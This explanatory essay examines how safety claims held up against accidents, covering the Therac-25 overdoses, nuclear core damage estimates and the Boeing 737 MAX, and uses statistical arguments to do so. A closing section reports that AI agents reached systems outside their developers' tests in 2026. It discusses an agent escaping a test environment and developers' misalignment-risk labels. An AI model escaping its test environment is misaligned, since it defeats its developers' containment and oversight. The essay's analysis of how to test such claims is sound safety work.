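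AECL had little evidence for that premise. Its quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant hours of use. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only at about one failure per 900 hours.

The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers told him it couldn't. He later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A typical dose is about 200 rads.

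Seven weeks later, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, overdosed another patient while displaying "no dose". AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected one of the small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. It changed the design to tolerate a failed switch, and told hospitals that this had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

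That admission undermines the 100,000. Suppose switch failures made up a share s of the total risk, and the new design made them 100,000 times rarer. The remaining risk, as a fraction of the original, is

(1 − s) + s/100,000

If the switches caused half the total risk, the change only halved that total. If they caused 99% of it, the machine became about 100 times safer. AECL's figure is right for the machine as a whole only if nothing except the switches could cause an overdose. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton accident, in which case the new switches may have made almost no difference.

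### How the claim hid the next failure

In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a modified machine. The hospital staff looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. The hospital's physicist later explained that, after an improvement of five orders of magnitude, the staff hadn't believed the machine could have malfunctioned. AECL sent two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

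Given what the staff believed, their conclusion was reasonable. Suppose the machine overdoses 1 patient in 10,000, and 1 in 100,000 gets a similar burn from something else. The odds are then ten to one that an overdose caused a given burn. If the staff believe the machine has become 100,000 times safer, the odds become 10,000 to one against an overdose. An exaggerated safety claim can therefore go uncorrected, because people who believe it won't record the failures that count against it.

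The next two overdoses happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years. After the first, in March 1986, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the fault. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital began using it again on 7 April and overdosed a second patient on 11 April. Both men died of their injuries.

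The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the machine's operator until they could produce the error at will. It occurred if the operator changed the treatment mode and finished editing within about eight seconds, because the software then did not detect the change. She had learned to type faster with practice, so the operational profile had changed although the program and the kind of work were the same.

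The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, but its hardware kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence only that its software and hardware were safe together. Like the engineers behind Ariane 501, AECL had reused old software in a machine with different requirements.

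### What AECL changed

In September 1985, before four of the six overdoses, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position. AECL did not install one. Canada's radiation regulator also wanted the machine to stop completely after a dose-rate malfunction, so that the operator couldn't continue by pressing a key. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could continue this way from five to three.

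The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan to correct it. In September, AECL wrote that its plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". In January 1987, before AECL had installed the changes, a second patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different software fault. An AECL manager said the planned changes would have prevented the overdose. The following month, the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals not to use the machine for routine treatment.

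The final plan included a circuit that stops the beam after one abnormal pulse, whatever the software does, and a device that shows the operator the exact position of the turntable. AECL also carried out a new safety analysis, which this time included software errors, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour that it justified by the software's past performance. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* objects that AECL used the same rate for every kind of software error, which is like assuming that every part of a car fails equally often.

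AECL hired a consultant to inspect the code. For two functions, the inspection couldn't provide much confidence that the software was reliable, so AECL added interlocks that didn't depend on the computer. This was a good response because the new safety argument no longer needed a software failure rate that nobody could establish. An FDA official wrote in 1987 that the agency couldn't be certain all the software faults had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. The safety claim, originally that an overdose was impossible, was now that other safeguards would stop the beam if the software failed.

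### Predicted and observed core melts

The nuclear industry also uses fault trees, and has calculated accident rates for much longer. In a probabilistic safety assessment, engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each will occur, and calculate how likely the plant's protections are to fail. They use these figures to calculate a core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year.

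Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, give the usual range of failure rates for light-water reactors, the most common type, as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They compare this with a record of 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years that includes the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That makes three accidents, or five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted separately. They warn that statistics from such small numbers are unreliable.

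Small numbers can still be enough to reject an extreme claim. If accidents are independent and the record covers 15,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least as many accidents as observed is as follows:

| Accidents counted | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 | If the rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Three Mile Island and Fukushima) | 44% | 1% |
| 3 (with Chernobyl) | 19% | 0.05% |
| 5 (with each damaged Fukushima reactor separate) | 2% | less than 0.0001% |

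A rate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with the first two counts. The third would justify rejecting that rate at the 5% significance level if the failures were independent, but one tsunami damaged all three reactors at Fukushima. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is hard to defend under any of the counts.

The first row leaves out Chernobyl because it was not a light-water reactor. A reviewer who excludes it for that reason should also subtract the reactor-years of all other non-light-water reactors. This would lower the percentages in that row, since there would be less time in which an accident could occur.

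The industry predicts that large releases of radioactivity will happen about a tenth as often as core damage. Chernobyl and Fukushima were two such releases in 15,000 reactor-years. Even at the cautious end of the predicted range, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of two or more was only 1%.

Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, uses Bayesian methods to conclude that the record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high confidence level. He finds the same under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards have varied over time and between regions. The table supports his conclusion for the lower predicted rates, but the record is arguably compatible with a prediction of 1 in 10,000.

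Part of the error may come from how engineers calculate the frequency. According to *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021), they commonly assume that the share of starting events that end in core damage equals the long-run probability that the protections are unavailable, which makes the result too optimistic. For example, a backup generator might be out of order 1% of the time on average, but at Fukushima the tsunami that endangered the reactors also disabled their generators.

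### Whether old accidents count against new reactors

Defenders of the calculations reply that the record combines accidents that shouldn't be counted together. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) describes several versions of this reply. One is that most assessments cover only some kinds of accident, such as those that begin inside the plant during normal operation, so comparing them with a record that includes tsunamis is unfair. Another is that every reactor is different. A third is that the industry learns from each accident, so the next one always happens at a plant that is not quite like the last.

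Wheatley and colleagues assessed how much the industry had learned by compiling 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimating how often accidents costing at least $20 million occurred per operating reactor. The rate fell from the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. Since about 1990 it has been roughly stable, at an estimated 2 to 3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The learning argument is therefore right about the earlier decades, but there is little sign of further improvement in the data.

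The cost of accidents changed too. Among those above $20 million, the median fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but extremely expensive accidents became more prominent. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174. For accidents since 1980, Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the probability of a cost above x million dollars is about

(20/x)^0.55

About 12% of these accidents would then cost more than $1 billion, and about 0.9% more than $100 billion. When the cost rises tenfold, the probability falls only about 3.5-fold, so the rarest accidents account for most of the expected harm. An industry can therefore have far fewer accidents without greatly reducing its total expected cost.

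Sornette and colleagues had earlier analysed 99 accidents and found no significant change in how costs were distributed. Neither dataset measures core damage directly. Wheatley and colleagues include accidents at mines, at fuel factories and during transport, and they found many of them through English-language press reports and documents. Their figures can help test whether the industry became safer, but their 2 to 3 in 1,000 is not comparable to a predicted core damage frequency.

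They also reject the idea that constant improvement makes statistics impossible. Insurers' customers learn from accidents too, yet insurers still estimate their risks. An analyst can test whether the accident rate has changed and allow for it, as Wheatley and colleagues did.

The industry's reply is more persuasive for a new design. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) says the French manufacturer Areva told a UK regulator that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years. It also cites historical estimates of about one meltdown in 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. Those meltdowns happened in other reactors, so they don't refute Areva's claim.

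But Areva can't then rely on the older reactors' successful years either. To support 1 in 1.6 million at 95% confidence from the EPR's own record, it would need about 4.8 million reactor-years without core damage. Until then, the claim rests on the calculation. If similar calculations for older reactors gave rates that were much too low, that is a reason to distrust the new figure, even if the new reactor is better.

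### Downer's four defences

Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asks why people still trusted nuclear risk calculations after the accident. Before 2011, officials and journalists often cited a figure of one severe accident per reactor in 100,000 years. Downer says that if this figure was right, Japan was incredibly unlucky, and that the accident should lower our confidence in the calculations even if they were correct. He sorts the explanations people gave into four defences.

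In the interpretive defence, experts deny that the calculation failed. They argue that engineers design a plant to withstand floods up to a certain height and promise nothing about higher waves. The American Nuclear Society said that Fukushima could be considered a "success" given the scale of the disaster. This argument is a fair defence of the claim that the plant could survive a wave of a given height, but not of a rate of one accident in 100,000 years, because people living near a plant need a figure that includes higher waves. To get from the first claim to the second, engineers have to estimate how often those waves arrive.

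The relevance defence is that Fukushima differs from other plants because its reactors were old or Japanese regulators were unusually lax. As with the EPR, anyone who excludes the plant's failures should also exclude its accident-free years. They should also be able to say, before another accident happens, which other plants they would exclude.

Those who use the compliance defence blame people who broke the rules. Newspapers reported, for example, that the plant's operator had concealed cracks in its pipes. A calculation that assumed operators would follow the rules may have been correct on that assumption. But the failure rate in use depends on how often operators do follow them, so an assessor needs evidence of that too.

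Under the redemption defence, experts admit the error and say that they have corrected it. After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that its assessments had given too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and it began to revise how it dealt with flooding. That was sensible, but as with Littlewood and Wright's repaired software, nobody knows how much safer the correction made the plants. Experts' confidence in a correction doesn't settle the question, since AECL had been just as confident about its new switches.

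Downer accepts that all four defences contain some truth, and that scientists are often right to keep a theory despite an awkward observation. But he objects that together the defences can excuse any accident. Windscale, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were all treated as exceptions. The objection is serious because the public cannot learn how often to expect an accident from a claimed rate that no accident could count against.

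He also draws on research arguing that such calculations can't work at all. The accident record doesn't establish this, because it is compatible with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) support the broader argument with a case study of how US regulators approved the AP1000 reactor. They conclude that reactor safety assessments have a different basis from most engineering knowledge.

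Regulators had heard similar doubts long before Fukushima. Downer recounts that Brookhaven National Laboratory refused to calculate accident probabilities for a major US study, published in 1975, because it thought that predicting them from so little data would be "charlatanism". In 1978, a review group found that people were misusing the study's results to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then conceded that the study's overall estimate was unreliable but continued to use the method. After Fukushima, it licensed two reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to the safety changes that might follow from its own review, and its chairman voted against the decision.

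### The Boeing 737 MAX

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), Downer argues that we can know how reliable airliners are, but not how reliable reactors are. One obvious difference is that airliners make millions of flights a year, so a wrong estimate soon shows up in the record. But a new model doesn't have that record yet, so its first passengers depend on the assumptions behind its certification.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had a new flight-control function called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise and counteract it within seconds. It therefore classed such a failure as less than catastrophic, and certification rules allow less severe failures to happen more often.

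In October 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the pilots lost control. The crash didn't show that sensors failed more often than Boeing had claimed, but it was strong evidence against the assumption about pilots. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. It also estimated that there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't correct the design. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software.

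In March 2019, MCAS activated by mistake on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after many other countries had done so. The two crashes killed 346 people.

After the first crash, the FAA should have grounded the aircraft until it had evidence that the instructions to pilots worked. Those instructions were supposed to keep passengers safe until Boeing changed the software, but they worked only if pilots could diagnose the failure quickly in a cockpit full of alarms, and the crash had just cast doubt on that assumption. The FAA's own figures may have made its decision to let the aircraft keep flying look reasonable, since fifteen crashes over several decades is one every few years, and Boeing expected to change the software much sooner than that.

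The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and did not activate repeatedly, and the FAA required new training before the aircraft returned to service. As with the Therac-25, the useful revision made the safety argument depend less on a doubtful premise, in this case that pilots would respond as Boeing had assumed.

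### AI developers in 2026

In 2026, AI agents reached computer systems outside the tests their developers were running. OpenAI paused some of its training and, in September, published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In the system cards it publishes with its models, Anthropic assesses misalignment risk, the risk that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. It called this risk "very low" in its card for Claude Opus 5 in July and "low" in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

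If a developer claims that an agent can't leave a test environment, a single escape refutes the claim, as in record C, and a pause is a reasonable response.

"Very low" and "low" don't specify a rate. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in 10 million, and an incident that would be strong evidence against the second figure might be compatible with the first. The change of wording is also hard to interpret because the two cards are about different models. Anthropic might have changed the wording because of the incidents, because the newer model was more capable, or because it had become more cautious in its choice of words.

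A developer may have good reason not to give a number, because with so little experience to draw on, a figure such as 1 in 10,000 could be as poorly founded as those in AECL's fault tree. But it can still make a verbal claim testable by stating beforehand which observations would change a model's rating from "very low" to "low", or from "low" to something worse. Reviewers could then check whether the developer had applied its own rule.

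### How the responses compare

| Claim | What the events did to it | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New switches made the Therac-25 100,000 times safer | Four more overdoses made it untenable | AECL added safeguards independent of the software |
| Reactors suffer core damage at most once in 100,000 years | The record justifies rejecting it as an average for past reactors | Defenders limited its scope or separated old reactors from new ones |
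| The EPR suffers core damage once in 1.6 million years | Accidents in other reactors cast doubt on the method only | No feasible operating record could confirm it |
| Pilots will quickly counteract a mistaken MCAS activation | The first crash cast serious doubt on it, and the second confirmed the problem | Boeing and the FAA revised the design and training |
| Misalignment risk is "very low" | Nobody can compare the phrase with a count | Anthropic used "low" for its next model |

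AECL and the FAA each already had reason to doubt a premise of their safety claims, but they revised those claims only after further accidents. Neither needed a more precise estimate of the failure rate to act sooner.

The nuclear industry's defenders changed the reference class, the group of reactors whose record counts for or against the claim. This can be legitimate, since a modern reactor may well be safer than one from the 1960s. But anyone who excludes the older reactors' accidents also loses their accident-free years as evidence, and needs other evidence to still claim a lower failure rate.

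The EPR claim and Anthropic's labels are both hard to test. Areva stated a rate so low that nobody will ever gather enough reactor-years to confirm it, though a single early core melt would be strong evidence against it. Anthropic's labels state no rate, so even an accident can't test them in this way unless Anthropic says what would count against them.
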